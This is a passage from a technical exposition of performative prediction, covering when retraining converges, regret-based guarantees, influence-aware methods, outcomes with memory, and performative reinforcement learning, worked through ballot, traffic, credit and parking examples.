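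However, training can converge without meeting the condition. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scored loan applicants, using 18,357 records from a public credit dataset and assuming that applicants changed three of their ten recorded features to look safer. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and failed to converge when they reacted strongly. A version that takes one gradient step per round also converged when reactions were weak, although none of the simulated settings met the theoretical condition for that version.

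Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, construct a problem on which each round of retraining multiplies the error by at least εβ/γ, so no proof could guarantee a faster rate under the same assumptions. They then consider fitting each new model to a weighted combination of all the datasets so far, which leaves the stable models unchanged and can at most halve that factor in the worst case. In their credit simulation, averaging the last two datasets instead of using only the latest nearly halved the change in loss that followed each early deployment. Averaging more datasets helped further, but by progressively less.

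Their worst case is a problem in which each round reveals only one more dimension, and the ballot forecaster's problem has just one. If she knows that the response is a straight line, two rounds are enough to determine it. A report of 0.6 led to 0.63 and a report of 0.63 led to 0.639, so the slope is 0.3 and the calibrated report is 0.643. She can calculate the other report, 0.75, from the same line, so she can choose which one to publish.

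### Small steps and single outcomes

In *repeated gradient descent*, the developer takes one step along the outcome-as-data gradient after each deployment instead of fully refitting the model. With a step size of 0.05, the ballot report moves 7 percent of the remaining distance to 0.643 each time. It converges to the same value as retraining, but more slowly.

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues proved this only for ε below γ/(β + γ), which is one half for squared error, and left open whether the method was less robust than retraining. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that it isn't, since gradient descent with a suitable step size converges whenever ε < γ/β. Beyond that point, it fails on some problems whatever the step size.

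These are worst-case results, and in a particular problem small steps can succeed where retraining fails. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes when the forecast is 30, and each extra minute in the forecast deters enough drivers to shorten the trip by 1.5 minutes. A forecast of 31 gives a trip of 28.5 minutes. Retraining makes 28.5 the next forecast, which gives a trip of 32.25 minutes, and the round after that gives 26.6, so the swings keep growing. A forecaster who moves only a tenth of the way towards the latest travel time goes from 31 to 30.75, which closes a quarter of the gap to 30. The travel time also moves back towards 30, so she closes a quarter of the remaining gap each round.

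Real training is also noisy. If the forecaster updates after a single vote, her report moves with the result, and publishing the new number changes the chance for the next town. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare *greedy deployment*, where she publishes after every update, with *lazy deployment*, where she makes many updates on data from the current forecast before publishing again. Both reach the stable model if ε < γ/β and the steps shrink suitably. After k greedy deployments, the expected squared error is proportional to 1/k, the same rate as without any performative effect. With lazy deployment, the error can shrink as any power of 1/k if she collects enough data between deployments. In the experiments, greedy deployment generally did better when influence was weak and lazy deployment did better when it was strong, presumably because stronger influence makes each noisy update disturb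 the data more.

### A guarantee for any response

All of these results require the response to be smooth and fairly weak. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) drops both requirements. Its theorem covers *online algorithms*, which choose a model, see an outcome, adjust and repeat. An algorithm's *external regret* after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, with both scored on the outcomes that occurred. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round goes to zero.

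By the theorem, if a developer runs any such algorithm and then picks one of its T models at random for each prediction, the mixture is performatively stable up to an error of Regret/T. This holds for any distribution map.

In each round the algorithm chooses its model before the outcome occurs, so the observed gap between its loss and a rival's equals the expected gap plus noise that averages to zero. Over all rounds, the observed gaps add up to the regret, so the rival's expected advantage over the mixture is at most Regret/T. As with K29, the proof works because the regret bounds hold even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the outcome.

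Many ordinary methods qualify. Online gradient descent has an error proportional to 1/√T if the loss is convex, and to (log T)/T if it is strongly convex. Retraining also qualifies if the developer fits each model to all the data so far instead of only the latest batch.

That change stops the cycle between 0 and 1 in the earlier example, where the event happens only if the report is below one half. A forecaster who reports the frequency over all past rounds publishes 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. These reports approach one half, and the event happens about half the time.

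The theorem applies only to the mixture, not to the last model. Randomising makes such a general result possible, since a single stable model may not exist. Even where one does exist, finding it can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium once εβ/γ is clearly above 1, according to a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that Farina and Perdomo cite. Nobody has an efficient general method for computing Nash equilibria.

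Stability of a mixture is also a weaker property than calibration. Suppose the response is q = 0.2 + 0.6p, and a forecaster publishes 0 in half the towns and 1 in the other half. The event happens in 20 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second, so her average loss is 0.2. The best single report on the pooled record is 0.5, which has a higher loss of 0.25, so her mixture is stable by the definition even though both of her reports are off by 20 percentage points. Gradient descent wouldn't produce this mixture, because with this slope it settles at the calibrated 0.5, but the theorem alone doesn't rule it out. In the ballot example, where b is below one half, the only stable mixture is to report 0.643 every time.

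Farina and Perdomo extend the result to several forecasters who influence the same outcome. If each runs a low-regret algorithm, none of them could do better on average by switching to a fixed model. Earlier guarantees for several forecasters required a joint limit on their influence that became harder to meet as their number grew. Farina and Perdomo also extend the result to outcomes that depend in any way on all earlier forecasts, as when voters remember last month's forecast. In that case, even if the forecasts never settle down, no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the outcomes that occurred.

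A low-regret algorithm may need many deployments, and developers can often make only a few. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. The paper's method uses each deployment to rule out some of the remaining models. In the ballot example, the developer would publish 0.5, see the measure pass 60 percent of the time and rule out everything lower, then publish 0.75, see 67.5 percent and rule out everything higher, and so on. When there are many parameters, each deployment rules out a portion of the possible models, and the developer then calculates how often to use each model she has tried.

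The number of deployments is roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of the accuracy required, and provably no method can do much better at high accuracy. This seems useful for a model with twenty parameters and impractical for one with a billion. The method helps most when influence is nearly strong enough to stop retraining from converging. With a slope of 0.95, retraining removes 5 percent of the error per round, while halving the range removes half. The resulting mixture also passes a stricter test, based on the slope of the loss, that the mixture of 0 and 1 fails. If εβ/γ is at most 1, the developer can replace the whole mixture with its average, which is a stable model.

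### What the regret leaves out

A forecaster can have no external regret even when a different report would have scored better, because in these theorems the rival model is scored on outcomes that the forecaster's own models produced. If she publishes 0.643 in every town, she has no external regret, because every other report has a higher loss on her own record. But she would have scored better by publishing 0.75, since that would have moved the vote.

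| Report published in every town | Average loss | Regret per town, outcomes held fixed | Regret per town, outcomes allowed to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.643 | 0.2296 | 0 | 0.0046 |
| 0.750 | 0.2250 | 0.0056 | 0 |

No report brings both kinds of regret to zero. An algorithm that minimises the first kind, external regret, ends at the calibrated report, while one that minimises the second ends at the highest-scoring report. The forecaster who reports 0.75 has an external regret of 0.0056 per town however many towns she forecasts, because a report of 0.675 would have scored better on the outcomes she recorded.

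### Methods that count the influence

A method needs information about the influence term to reach 0.75. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) estimate the term by multiplying the loss after each outcome by the rate at which a higher report changes the log-probability of that outcome. At a report of 0.6, a pass gives 0.16 × 0.3/0.63 = 0.076, and a failure gives 0.36 × (−0.3/0.37) = −0.292. Their average, weighted by the chances of 0.63 and 0.37, is −0.06, which is the influence term in the first table. The developer adds the estimated term to the outcome-as-data gradient and takes a gradient descent step as usual.

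The formula uses both b and q, so she has to know the response already or have a good model of it. Cyffers and colleagues call this unrealistic in practice. Their alternative needs a model of how deployment shifts the data, but not of the data's whole distribution. It is also less noisy. In an example with normally distributed data, the variance of the earlier estimate grows with the square of the number of dimensions, while the variance of theirs doesn't depend on it. But their method differentiates each data point with respect to the parameters. That makes sense for loan applicants who slightly raise their recorded income, but not for a vote, because it can only pass or fail.

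Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) instead learn the response by experiment. In the first stage, the developer deploys randomly chosen models and estimates how deployment changes the data. In the second, she calculates the best model offline. They assume that deployment only shifts or rescales the data. For the ballot measure, the first stage would be to publish different forecasts in similar towns and fit a line to the results.

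Spacing the forecasts widely greatly reduces the number of towns she needs. To estimate b with a standard error of 0.1, she would need about 500 towns at each forecast if the two forecasts were 0.45 and 0.75, but about 50,000 at each if they were 0.6 and 0.63. An error of 0.1 in the slope would still have a serious effect on the best report she calculates. If her line passes through the right midpoint, she will calculate a best report of 0.68 with an estimated slope of 0.2, and 0.95 with an estimated slope of 0.4.

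She could also skip modeling the response, try different reports, and move toward the one with the lower loss. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) use trial-and-error methods of this general kind, which calculate no gradients. Starting from 0.643, she publishes 0.593 in some towns and 0.693 in others. The average losses are 0.2349 and 0.2263, so she moves up. If she had tested the same two numbers offline on the records from 0.643, both would have had a loss of 0.2321 and she would have stayed where she was. The trial losses include the effect of the influence term, so she doesn't have to write it down. However, she needs more than 2,000 towns at each report to distinguish the two trial losses from chance, and Cyffers and colleagues object that such methods need many deployments and scale badly with the number of parameters. Reward-based training is also trial and error, and it picks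 up the influence term if the outcome arrives before the training episode ends.

Selection among finished models can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Suppose a company trains three forecasters by ordinary supervised learning, and small differences in training lead them to publish 0.62, 0.65 and 0.70. It uses each one in a separate set of towns for a year and keeps the one with the lowest average loss. The losses are 0.2318, 0.2290 and 0.2260, so it keeps the forecaster that publishes 0.70, although the one that publishes 0.65 is much better calibrated. If the company then makes new variants of the winner and repeats the process, the report drifts towards 0.75. Retraining the winner on data from its own towns between rounds would move the report back towards 0.643, and the end point would depend on the relative strength of selection and retraining.

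The strength of selection depends on how easily the difference in score can be detected. For the ballot measure, the company would need about 14,000 towns per model to tell 0.75 from 0.643 by score with reasonable confidence, so noise would mostly hide the effect. In the bank run example, about 340 cases per model would show that forecasting a run with certainty scores better than the calibrated 0.1. The company can prevent this kind of selection by scoring all the candidates on the same towns, where one published forecast has already shaped the outcome. The candidate closest to the observed frequency then scores best.

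The table gives the end point of each method for the ballot measure, assuming plenty of data.

| Method | What it treats as fixed | What the developer must know or try | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining on the latest data | Outcomes under the last report | Nothing beyond ordinary records | 0.643; can cycle for other responses or losses |
| Gradient descent on observed outcomes, in one batch or one at a time | Each observed outcome | Nothing beyond ordinary records | 0.643, more slowly |
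| Any online algorithm with low external regret | The whole record of outcomes | Must be willing to randomise among past models | 0.643; for other responses, a stable mixture |
| Search by elimination | Outcomes under each report tried | Deployments in proportion to the number of parameters | 0.643; for other responses, a stable mixture |
| Gradient with an estimated influence term | Nothing, if the model of the response is right | The form and strength of the response | 0.75 |
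| Random deployments, then calculation | The fitted response | Widely spaced trial reports | 0.75, or wherever an error in the slope leads |
| Trial perturbations | Nothing | Many deployments near the current report | 0.75 |
| Selection among whole models by realised score | Nothing, if each model has its own towns | A separate population for each candidate | The candidate with the lowest loss, near 0.75 if the range is wide enough |

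## Allowing for outcomes that remember earlier predictions

The end points worked out so far depend on the assumption that voters respond only to the current forecast and finish responding before the forecaster collects her data. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the basic theory doesn't specify how long a response takes. Traffic may settle into a new pattern within hours of a navigation system changing its advice, while loan applicants may need years to learn how best to respond to a new credit model. If the bank retrains its model every few months, each batch of data reflects several past models.

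If the developer waits until everyone has adapted, the basic theory applies again, but the wait may be impractically long, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution to that. They also describe a subtler problem. A developer who can perfectly simulate the response people eventually settle into can deploy the best model for it straight away, but that model isn't the best one while people are still adapting.

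### The transition map

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replaced the distribution map with a *transition map*. It takes the previous distribution d as well as the deployed model θ, and gives the next distribution:

d′ = Tr(d; θ).

They give three examples.

- **Groups that respond late.** The population consists of k equal groups. One responds to the current model, another to the model before it, and so on back to the model from k − 1 rounds ago.
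- **Geometric decay.** The next distribution is a mixture, (1 − δ)d + δD(θ), where D(θ) is the response people would eventually settle on. The influence of old models fades by the same factor each round.
- **Markov transitions.** Each model has a table of probabilities for moving from one state to another, such as from good credit to default, and the next distribution comes from applying that table to the current one.

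To give the ballot example a memory, suppose that towns vote on a similar measure every year. Each year a third of them, chosen at random, repeat their last result, and the rest respond to the new forecast as before. Then

new chance = ⅓ × old chance + ⅔ × (0.45 + 0.3p).

This is geometric decay with δ = ⅔, and it is also a Markov transition. With a report of 0.6, a town that passed the last measure passes the next one with probability 0.753, and a town that rejected it passes the next one with probability 0.42.

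If the forecaster publishes the same p every year, the chance moves two-thirds of the remaining way to 0.45 + 0.3p each year and converges to that value. Brown and colleagues call the limiting distribution the model's *fixed-point distribution*. A *stable pair* is a model and its fixed-point distribution, provided the model has the lowest loss on that distribution. A model's *long-run loss* is its average loss on its fixed-point distribution, and an optimal model has the lowest long-run loss.

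Under these definitions the memory changes neither of the ballot reports. The settled response is still 0.45 + 0.3p, so the calibrated report is 0.643 and the report with the lowest long-run loss is 0.75. But the path to them is different. Suppose the forecaster has published 0.643 for years and switches to 0.75. In the first year the chance of passing rises only to 0.664, and her average loss is 0.2304, which is worse than the 0.2296 she had before. From the second year it is 0.2268 or lower, and it falls towards 0.2250. (Whether training credits her with the later years' scores is a separate matter, which depends on where the training episode ends.)

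### Retraining when outcomes have a memory

Suppose the forecaster first publishes 0.6, in towns that have never seen a forecast, and then each year publishes the previous year's frequency. With memory, her reports are 0.6, 0.62, 0.631, 0.636 and 0.639, compared with 0.6, 0.63, 0.639 and 0.642 without it.

Her report is always last year's chance, so last year's chance affects the new one with a weight of ⅓ directly and ⅔ × 0.3 = 0.2 through the forecast. Each round therefore leaves ⅓ + 0.2 = 0.533 of the error, compared with 0.3 before. She needs six rounds instead of four to get within 0.001 of the calibrated report.

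Memory can also speed up retraining. With the self-defeating response 0.75 − 0.3p, each round leaves ⅓ − 0.2 = 0.133 of the error, so her error shrinks faster than it would without memory. Memory can even make retraining converge when it otherwise wouldn't. The travel forecaster's retraining in the last section swung ever more widely because each extra minute in the forecast shortened the trip by 1.5 minutes. If a third of each trip time carries over from the last one, an error of one minute becomes ⅓ − 1 = −0.67 minutes, then 0.44, and retraining converges. The drivers who haven't reacted yet damp the swings, much as small steps did.

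Brown and colleagues prove a general condition for convergence. They call the transition map ε-*jointly sensitive* if

distance between Tr(d; θ) and Tr(d′; θ′) ≤ ε × (distance between d and d′ + distance between θ and θ′).

With β and γ as before, retraining converges to a unique stable pair if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

The proof compares any two situations, each a distribution and a model, and defines their total distance as the sum of the two distances in the brackets. After one round, the new distributions are at most ε times that total apart. The models refit on them are at most β/γ times as far apart as the new distributions. The new total is therefore at most ε(1 + β/γ) times the old one. If that factor is below 1, the total distance between any two starting situations shrinks to zero over repeated rounds.

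For squared error β = γ, so ε must be below one half, whereas the memoryless theorem only required ε below 1. In the ballot example, a change in the old chance carries through at a rate of ⅓ and a change in the report at a rate of 0.2, so ε is ⅓, the larger of the two. The theorem then guarantees that at most 0.667 of the total distance remains after each round, a slightly looser bound than the example's 0.533.

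The stricter condition is necessary, as Brown and colleagues show with a small example. The outcome is a number instead of a yes-or-no event, and the loss is squared error. The next outcome is

1 + ε × last outcome + ε × report.

With ε = 0.6 and no memory term, the outcome is 1 + 0.6 × report. Each retraining sets the report to the last outcome, so a report of 1 is followed by reports of 1.6, 1.96, 2.18 and so on, approaching 2.5. The memory term adds another 0.6 times the last outcome, so each outcome is 1 + 1.2 times the one before. Starting from 1, the outcomes are 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and so on, growing without limit.

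If she holds her report fixed, the outcome settles at 2.5 + 1.5 × report. One round's influence has a slope of only 0.6, but memory accumulates it into a long-run slope of 1.5, and retraining doesn't converge when that slope is above 1. The general condition rearranges to ε/(1 − ε) < γ/β, and Brown and colleagues prove that ε/(1 − ε) is the most sensitive that the settled response can be. Their condition therefore amounts to the memoryless one applied to the settled response. Retraining converges for the ballot measure because its memory replaces part of the current response, whereas in the counterexample the memory adds to it.

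The same substitution gives the bound on the distance between stable and optimal models. If ε is below 1, every stable model and every optimal model lie within

2Lε / (γ(1 − ε))

of each other, with L as before. For the ballot measure this is 0.5, compared with a true distance of 0.107. Applying the memoryless formula to the settled response, whose slope is 0.3, gives the tighter bound of 0.3 from the earlier section. A single ε has to cover both the memory and the influence, so it treats the report as if it mattered as much as the past does.

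All of this assumes that the developer sees the whole distribution each round. With finite samples, Brown and colleagues' guarantee requires 2ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, which the ballot example does not satisfy, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of recorded features.

### Retrain every round, or wait?

The alternative is to keep each model in place until the response has nearly settled, then retrain. Brown and colleagues call this *delayed* repeated risk minimisation. For the ballot measure, keeping the same report for n years leaves (⅓)ⁿ of the old chance in the data. The comparison over twelve years follows.

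| Years each report stays in place | Retrainings in twelve years | Error left by each retraining | Error left after twelve years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 53% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 6 | 38% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 4 | 33% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 3 | 31% | 2.9% |

Each retraining reduces the error more if she waits longer before it, but never by enough to make up for the years spent waiting. However long she waits, the error left by one retraining can't fall below 30 percent, the figure when outcomes have no memory of earlier predictions.

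Waiting can even prevent convergence. If the travel forecaster holds each forecast for two rounds, the drivers whose slow response used to damp the swings have mostly adjusted by the time she updates. Each error of one minute then becomes an error of −1.22 minutes, so the forecasts are unstable again.

The general theorems also favor retraining every round, which gets within a distance Δ of the stable model in a number of rounds proportional to log(1/Δ). The delayed method may need a number proportional to log²(1/Δ), and its proof also requires ε/(1 − ε) < γ/(2β), which for squared error means ε < 1/3.

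Brown and colleagues tested both schedules on the credit-scoring simulation that Perdomo and colleagues had used. They copied its records into three groups. When the bank deployed a model, the first group adjusted its features to that model at once, while the second was still responding to the previous model and the third to the one before that. A strength parameter, set to 1, 25 or 75, determined how far applicants moved their features. The bank retrained either every round or every third round, when all the groups had adjusted to the current model. Each run lasted 300 rounds.

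At strengths 1 and 25, waiting took fewer retrainings to converge, but retraining every round took less elapsed time at every setting tested. The ballot measure example shows why. With three equal groups of voters who lag by zero, one and two years, each three-year stretch of yearly retraining eventually leaves about 19 percent of the error it started with, using three retrainings. Waiting leaves 30 percent, using one. So waiting may be reasonable for a bank if each retraining is expensive, perhaps because a regulator has to approve every new model, but otherwise the bank has little reason to wait.

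Below strength 75, both schedules performed about equally well, reaching high accuracy long before the models stopped changing. At strength 75, accuracy rose much more slowly under the waiting schedule. The results were similar when the three groups started from different random samples of the records, except that retraining every round converged more slowly from some starting points at strength 75.

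The authors also guessed that waiting would be fairer to the slower groups, since it lets everyone catch up before the bank learns from them. At strength 25, they counted how often each group received a favourable prediction, meaning that default was unlikely. Over the first ten rounds, the quickest group received 2.37 percent more favourable predictions than the slowest under constant retraining, and 2.09 percent more under waiting. After about ten rounds the gap closed under both schedules, and they conclude that neither has a clear advantage.

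For groups that respond late, joint sensitivity is always at least 1, so the main theorem doesn't apply. Brown and colleagues prove separately that both schedules converge if ε < γ/β, where ε here is the sensitivity of each group's eventual response. As expected, this is the same condition as in the memoryless case, because a delay postpones the response without increasing it.

### Learning from one case at a time

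In *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, Li and Wai (2021) let each sample depend on the previous one as well as on the model. The learner publishes a new model after every update, as in greedy deployment. The samples form a *controlled Markov chain*, a random sequence in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the learner's model.

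In the ballot example, suppose the forecaster follows a single town. If the report stays at 0.643, the town passes the measure 76 percent of the time after a pass and 43 percent of the time after a failure. The measure passes 64.3 percent of the time overall, but the results come in streaks. The next outcome-as-data gradient tends to push the report too high after a pass and too low after a failure, so it is *biased*. The learner could remove the bias by holding the model fixed until the effect of earlier results fades, but Li and Wai show that this isn't necessary.

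They prove that the expected squared distance to the stable model shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k steps, the same rate as for independent samples, provided that ε < γ/β and the steps are small enough. The condition on ε is looser than that of Brown and colleagues because ε here measures the response of the settled distribution, which already accounts for the memory. The constant in front of 1/k grows with the time the chain takes to forget, and the memory also limits how large the steps may be. Without strong convexity, they prove only that the method approaches a point where the slope of the performative risk is small but not necessarily zero, and the remaining slope depends on how strongly the data respond.

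Their simplest experiment is close to the ballot example. The learner estimates the mean of data, and that mean is 10 plus 0.1 times the learner's last estimate. Each new sample is a weighted average of the previous sample and a fresh draw with a standard deviation of 50. The stable estimate is 10/0.9, or about 11.1, and the method approached it at the predicted rate. Stronger memory gave smaller errors in this case, because averaging over past draws makes the samples less variable. In a credit simulation, only five applicants at a time improved their features, each by a partial step. The method also reached the stable model there, slightly more slowly when the applicants took smaller steps.

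### Finding the best long-run report

Brown and colleagues and Li and Wai all treat the outcomes as data, so their methods end at the calibrated report. Finding 0.75 is harder when outcomes have memory, because deploying a model once no longer reveals its long-run loss. A one-year trial comparing forecasts of 0.693 and 0.593 would show only two-thirds of the difference they eventually make to the vote.

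In *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) assume geometric decay and handle this by holding each decision for an *epoch* of several rounds before taking a gradient step that includes the influence term. They prove that this converges to the optimum, under assumptions that make the long-run loss strongly convex. It takes only a logarithmic factor more rounds in total than the corresponding methods need without memory. The epoch has to be long enough for the influence to appear. For example, a ballot forecaster who counted only the influence that appears within one year would use a slope of 0.2 instead of 0.3 and stop at 0.70.

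They tested the method on data from SFpark, a San Francisco programme that changed parking prices about every eight weeks to keep 60 to 80 percent of spaces full. The prices are meant to change occupancy, and the loss measures how far occupancy is from 70 percent. On one block near Fisherman's Wharf, they estimated that an extra dollar an hour eventually lowers occupancy by about 15 percentage points, and that 95.9 percent of the old pattern persists from one week to the next. At that rate, only about 28 percent of the response has appeared after eight weeks, and it takes nearly 17 weeks to reach half. Changing prices every eight weeks still worked well in their simulations. A version of the method that is given how drivers respond got closer to the best price with longer epochs. A version that uses only the resulting loss did better with frequent price changes, because it needs many trials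 to average out the noise. The best epoch length also varied by block.

All of these results come from simulations. The authors fitted a straight line to occupancy and price at the start and end of the programme and used it to simulate drivers' responses, so nobody knows how real drivers would have responded to the prices the method produced.

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, avoid the wait by estimating how it would end. Their method looks back over recent rounds and uses the differences between them to estimate two rates: how much the next distribution changes with the model, and how much it changes with the previous distribution. For the ballot measure these are 0.2 and ⅓. The long-run slope is then

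0.2 / (1 − ⅓) = 0.3,

because a third of each year's effect carries over into the next, a third of that into the year after, and so on. The forecaster can use this slope in the influence term at once.

Izzo and colleagues gave each method 50 deployments and varied how long it took for 99 percent of the past's influence on the data to fade. Their method's loss stayed close to the best possible even when this took 64 rounds, longer than the experiment itself. Methods designed for the memoryless case fell further behind as the memory lengthened, even though the researchers tuned each one separately. In a simulation where spammers gradually rewrote their messages, Izzo and colleagues' method found the optimal spam filter in six deployments. Repeated gradient descent settled at the stable filter, whose loss was about 10 percent higher.

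The guarantee is weaker than these results suggest because it covers only slow convergence to a point where the slope of the long-run loss is nearly zero, and it assumes that the developer knows the general form of the data's distribution. The proof also adds small random changes to each deployed model, since the effects of the model and the previous distribution can't be separated if the two always change together.

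### What a wrong no-memory assumption looks like

A forecaster who retrains every year has that difficulty. Her report always equals last year's frequency, so she can't tell from her records whether this year's result followed the report or the memory. Without memory, two rounds of retraining were enough to work out the whole response. With memory, a report of 0.6 led to a frequency of 0.62, and a report of 0.62 led to 0.631, so the same method gives the line 0.3 + 0.533p. That line fits every later year of retraining exactly and gives the right calibrated report, 0.643. But its slope is above one half, so she would calculate that the best report is 1, with an expected loss of 0.167. If she kept publishing 1, the measure would end up passing 75 percent of the time, and her loss would be 0.25, worse than the calibrated report's 0.2296.

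A one-year experiment errs in the other direction. If she publishes 0.45 in some towns and 0.75 in others, none of which has seen a forecast before, the measure passes 59 percent of the time in the first group and 65 percent in the second. The fitted line is 0.5 + 0.2p, which gives a calibrated report of 0.625 and a best report of 0.667, both too low.

Running the experiment for longer would reveal the mistake. If she keeps publishing 0.625, the measure passes 62.5 percent of the time in the first year, 63.3 percent in the second and eventually nearly 63.8 percent. The calibration gap changes while her report stays the same, which can't happen if the outcome depends only on the current report and nothing else is changing.

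Outcomes usually change for other reasons too. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the assumption that past deployments fully determine the data and lets some of the data shift for outside reasons, so the stable and optimal models also drift. In her records, a growing interest in ballot measures would look much like memory of earlier predictions.

Comparing towns with different forecast histories separates the effect of memory from that of an outside trend. Suppose two similar groups of towns have seen forecasts of 0.45 and 0.75 for years, and this year she publishes 0.6 in both. Without memory, the measure passes equally often in each group, whatever the outside trend. With memory, it passes 61.5 percent of the time in one and 64.5 percent in the other. She would need about 4,000 towns in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, so the test is largely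 hypothetical for a ballot measure, though a lender or a music platform could run it easily.

She should also check whether the last result predicts her errors. In the ballot example it does. Publishing 0.792 after a pass and 0.375 after a failure would be calibrated in both kinds of town and would lower the average loss to 0.190, compared with 0.225 for the best single report. This check is weaker evidence of memory than the comparison of histories, because towns that differ permanently in their politics would produce the same pattern without any memory of forecasts.

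If the two groups of towns still differ after many years of identical forecasts, the theory of Brown and colleagues doesn't apply, because it assumes that under any given model the population settles into the same state wherever it started. Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, study a case where retraining can lead to different final populations. Groups of users grow if a system predicts them accurately and shrink if it doesn't, and the developer keeps retraining on whoever remains. If there are two groups and the model always fits the current population as well as possible, one group typically takes over, and which one can depend on their initial shares. Training with limited data, or on a substitute for the true loss, can let both survive. If the developer trains only once, the group that the first model predicted best takes over, and measured accuracy rises although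 the model never changes, because the remaining users are easier to predict.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. They recommend reading their theorems as conditional statements that ordinary retraining is sensible if the world doesn't react too strongly to the past or to the current model. Farina and Perdomo's theorem on online algorithms needs no such condition, but it doesn't establish whether the forecasts ever settle.

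## Allowing for policies that change their environment

So far the forecasters have published a number and left other people to act on it. A navigation system acts directly by picking a road for each driver, and the drivers it sends to a road slow traffic there. Such a system follows a policy, and researchers usually study policies with a *Markov decision process*. This has states (where the driver is), actions (which road to suggest), a reward for each action in each state, and a *transition function*, which gives the probability of each next state. A discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

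Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that rewards and transitions stay the same whichever policy the developer deploys. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, let both depend on the deployed policy. Let V(π, π′) be the average total reward of policy π′ in the environment that results from deploying π. The two definitions from performative prediction then carry over, with reward in place of loss:

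- π is performatively stable if V(π, π) ≥ V(π, π′) for every π′.
- π is performatively optimal if V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π′) for every π′.

### Two routes

Suppose a navigation company sends a share x of its drivers along route A and the rest along route B. Route A pays each driver 1 − 0.8x, because it gets crowded, and route B always pays 0.5. The average reward is

x(1 − 0.8x) + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5 + 0.5x − 0.8x².

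At the stable share, the two routes give the same reward, so 1 − 0.8x = 0.5 and x = 0.625. The average reward is then 0.5, the same as if the company never used route A. At the optimal share of 0.3125, route A gives a reward of 0.75 and the average reward is 0.578.

The slope of the average reward is 0.5 − 1.6x, or (0.5 − 0.8x) − 0.8x. The first part is what one more driver gains by switching to A at its current reward. The second part is the reward that driver takes away from everyone already on A, and it corresponds to the influence term. The condition for a stable policy leaves this term out. Taking influence into account meant misleading voters in the ballot forecaster's case, but here it means keeping a road uncrowded, which drivers would presumably want.

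Retraining doesn't even find the stable share. Suppose the company starts with nobody on route A, where the reward would be 1. The best policy in that environment sends everyone to A. The reward there drops to 0.2, so the next policy sends everyone to B, and the cycle repeats. The average reward alternates between 0.5 and 0.2. Each policy sends everyone to one route because, with the rewards on each route held fixed, the average reward is a straight line in x and so is highest at one end. The forecaster who minimised absolute error cycled in the same way.

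Adding curvature to the reward stops the cycle. Suppose the company subtracts half the square of the new share from the reward it maximises. If the last share was x, the best next share is then 0.5 − 0.8x. Starting from 0, the shares are 0.5, 0.1, 0.42, 0.164 and so on, converging to about 0.278.

The average reward at 0.278 is 0.577, almost the best possible, but this is partly luck. The x²/2 penalty has a slope of x, and the crowding cost that retraining ignores has a slope of 0.8x, so the penalty roughly substitutes for the crowding cost. A penalty of 0.4x² would match the crowding cost and put the balance point at 0.3125, but each error would then return at full size with the opposite sign, and retraining would never settle. A penalty of x² settles much faster than x²/2, but at a share of 0.179, where the average reward is only 0.564. A stronger penalty therefore makes retraining steadier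 but moves its end point further from the one that the rewards alone would give.

### Occupancy measures

Most problems have more than one state, and their transitions can change too. To handle this, Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its *occupancy measure* d(s, a), the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's total reward is the sum of d(s, a) times r(s, a), where r(s, a) is the reward for that action. Dividing each d(s, a) by the total for state s recovers the policy. In the two-route example, where each driver makes one choice, the occupancy measure is the pair (x, 1 − x).

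Only some tables of numbers are possible occupancy measures. Visits to each state must balance:

visits to s = chance of starting in s + γ × arrivals in s from every state.

The arrivals depend on the transition function. Suppose a motorway gets a driver to the city in one step with probability 0.9 when it is quiet and 0.6 when it is busy. With γ = 0.9, a policy that always suggests the motorway has an occupancy of 0.81 for arriving in the city when the road is quiet. Once the company deploys that policy and the motorway fills up, the occupancy falls to 0.54, and no policy that relies on the motorway can reach 0.81.

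Retraining is harder in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, where each deployment changes the data but the developer can choose from the same models in every round. In reinforcement learning, a deployment can also change which occupancy measures are possible. The convergence proof of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't apply directly because it compares the same set of models on two datasets.

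Mandal and colleagues get around this by switching to the *dual* problem. They assign a variable to each state's balance equation, which measures roughly how much one more visit to that state would be worth. The possible values of these variables are the same in every round, and a change in the transitions alters only the function being minimised. They then show that each round of retraining brings any two sets of values closer together, and translate the result back to occupancy measures.

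### How strong a penalty?

A stable occupancy measure exists whenever the rewards and transitions respond to the policy without jumps. Mandal and colleagues prove this with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a relative of Brouwer's. As the two routes show, retraining may still miss it. Their convergence result therefore adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared occupancies. With S states, retraining converges to the stable point of the penalised problem if

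λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5S ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

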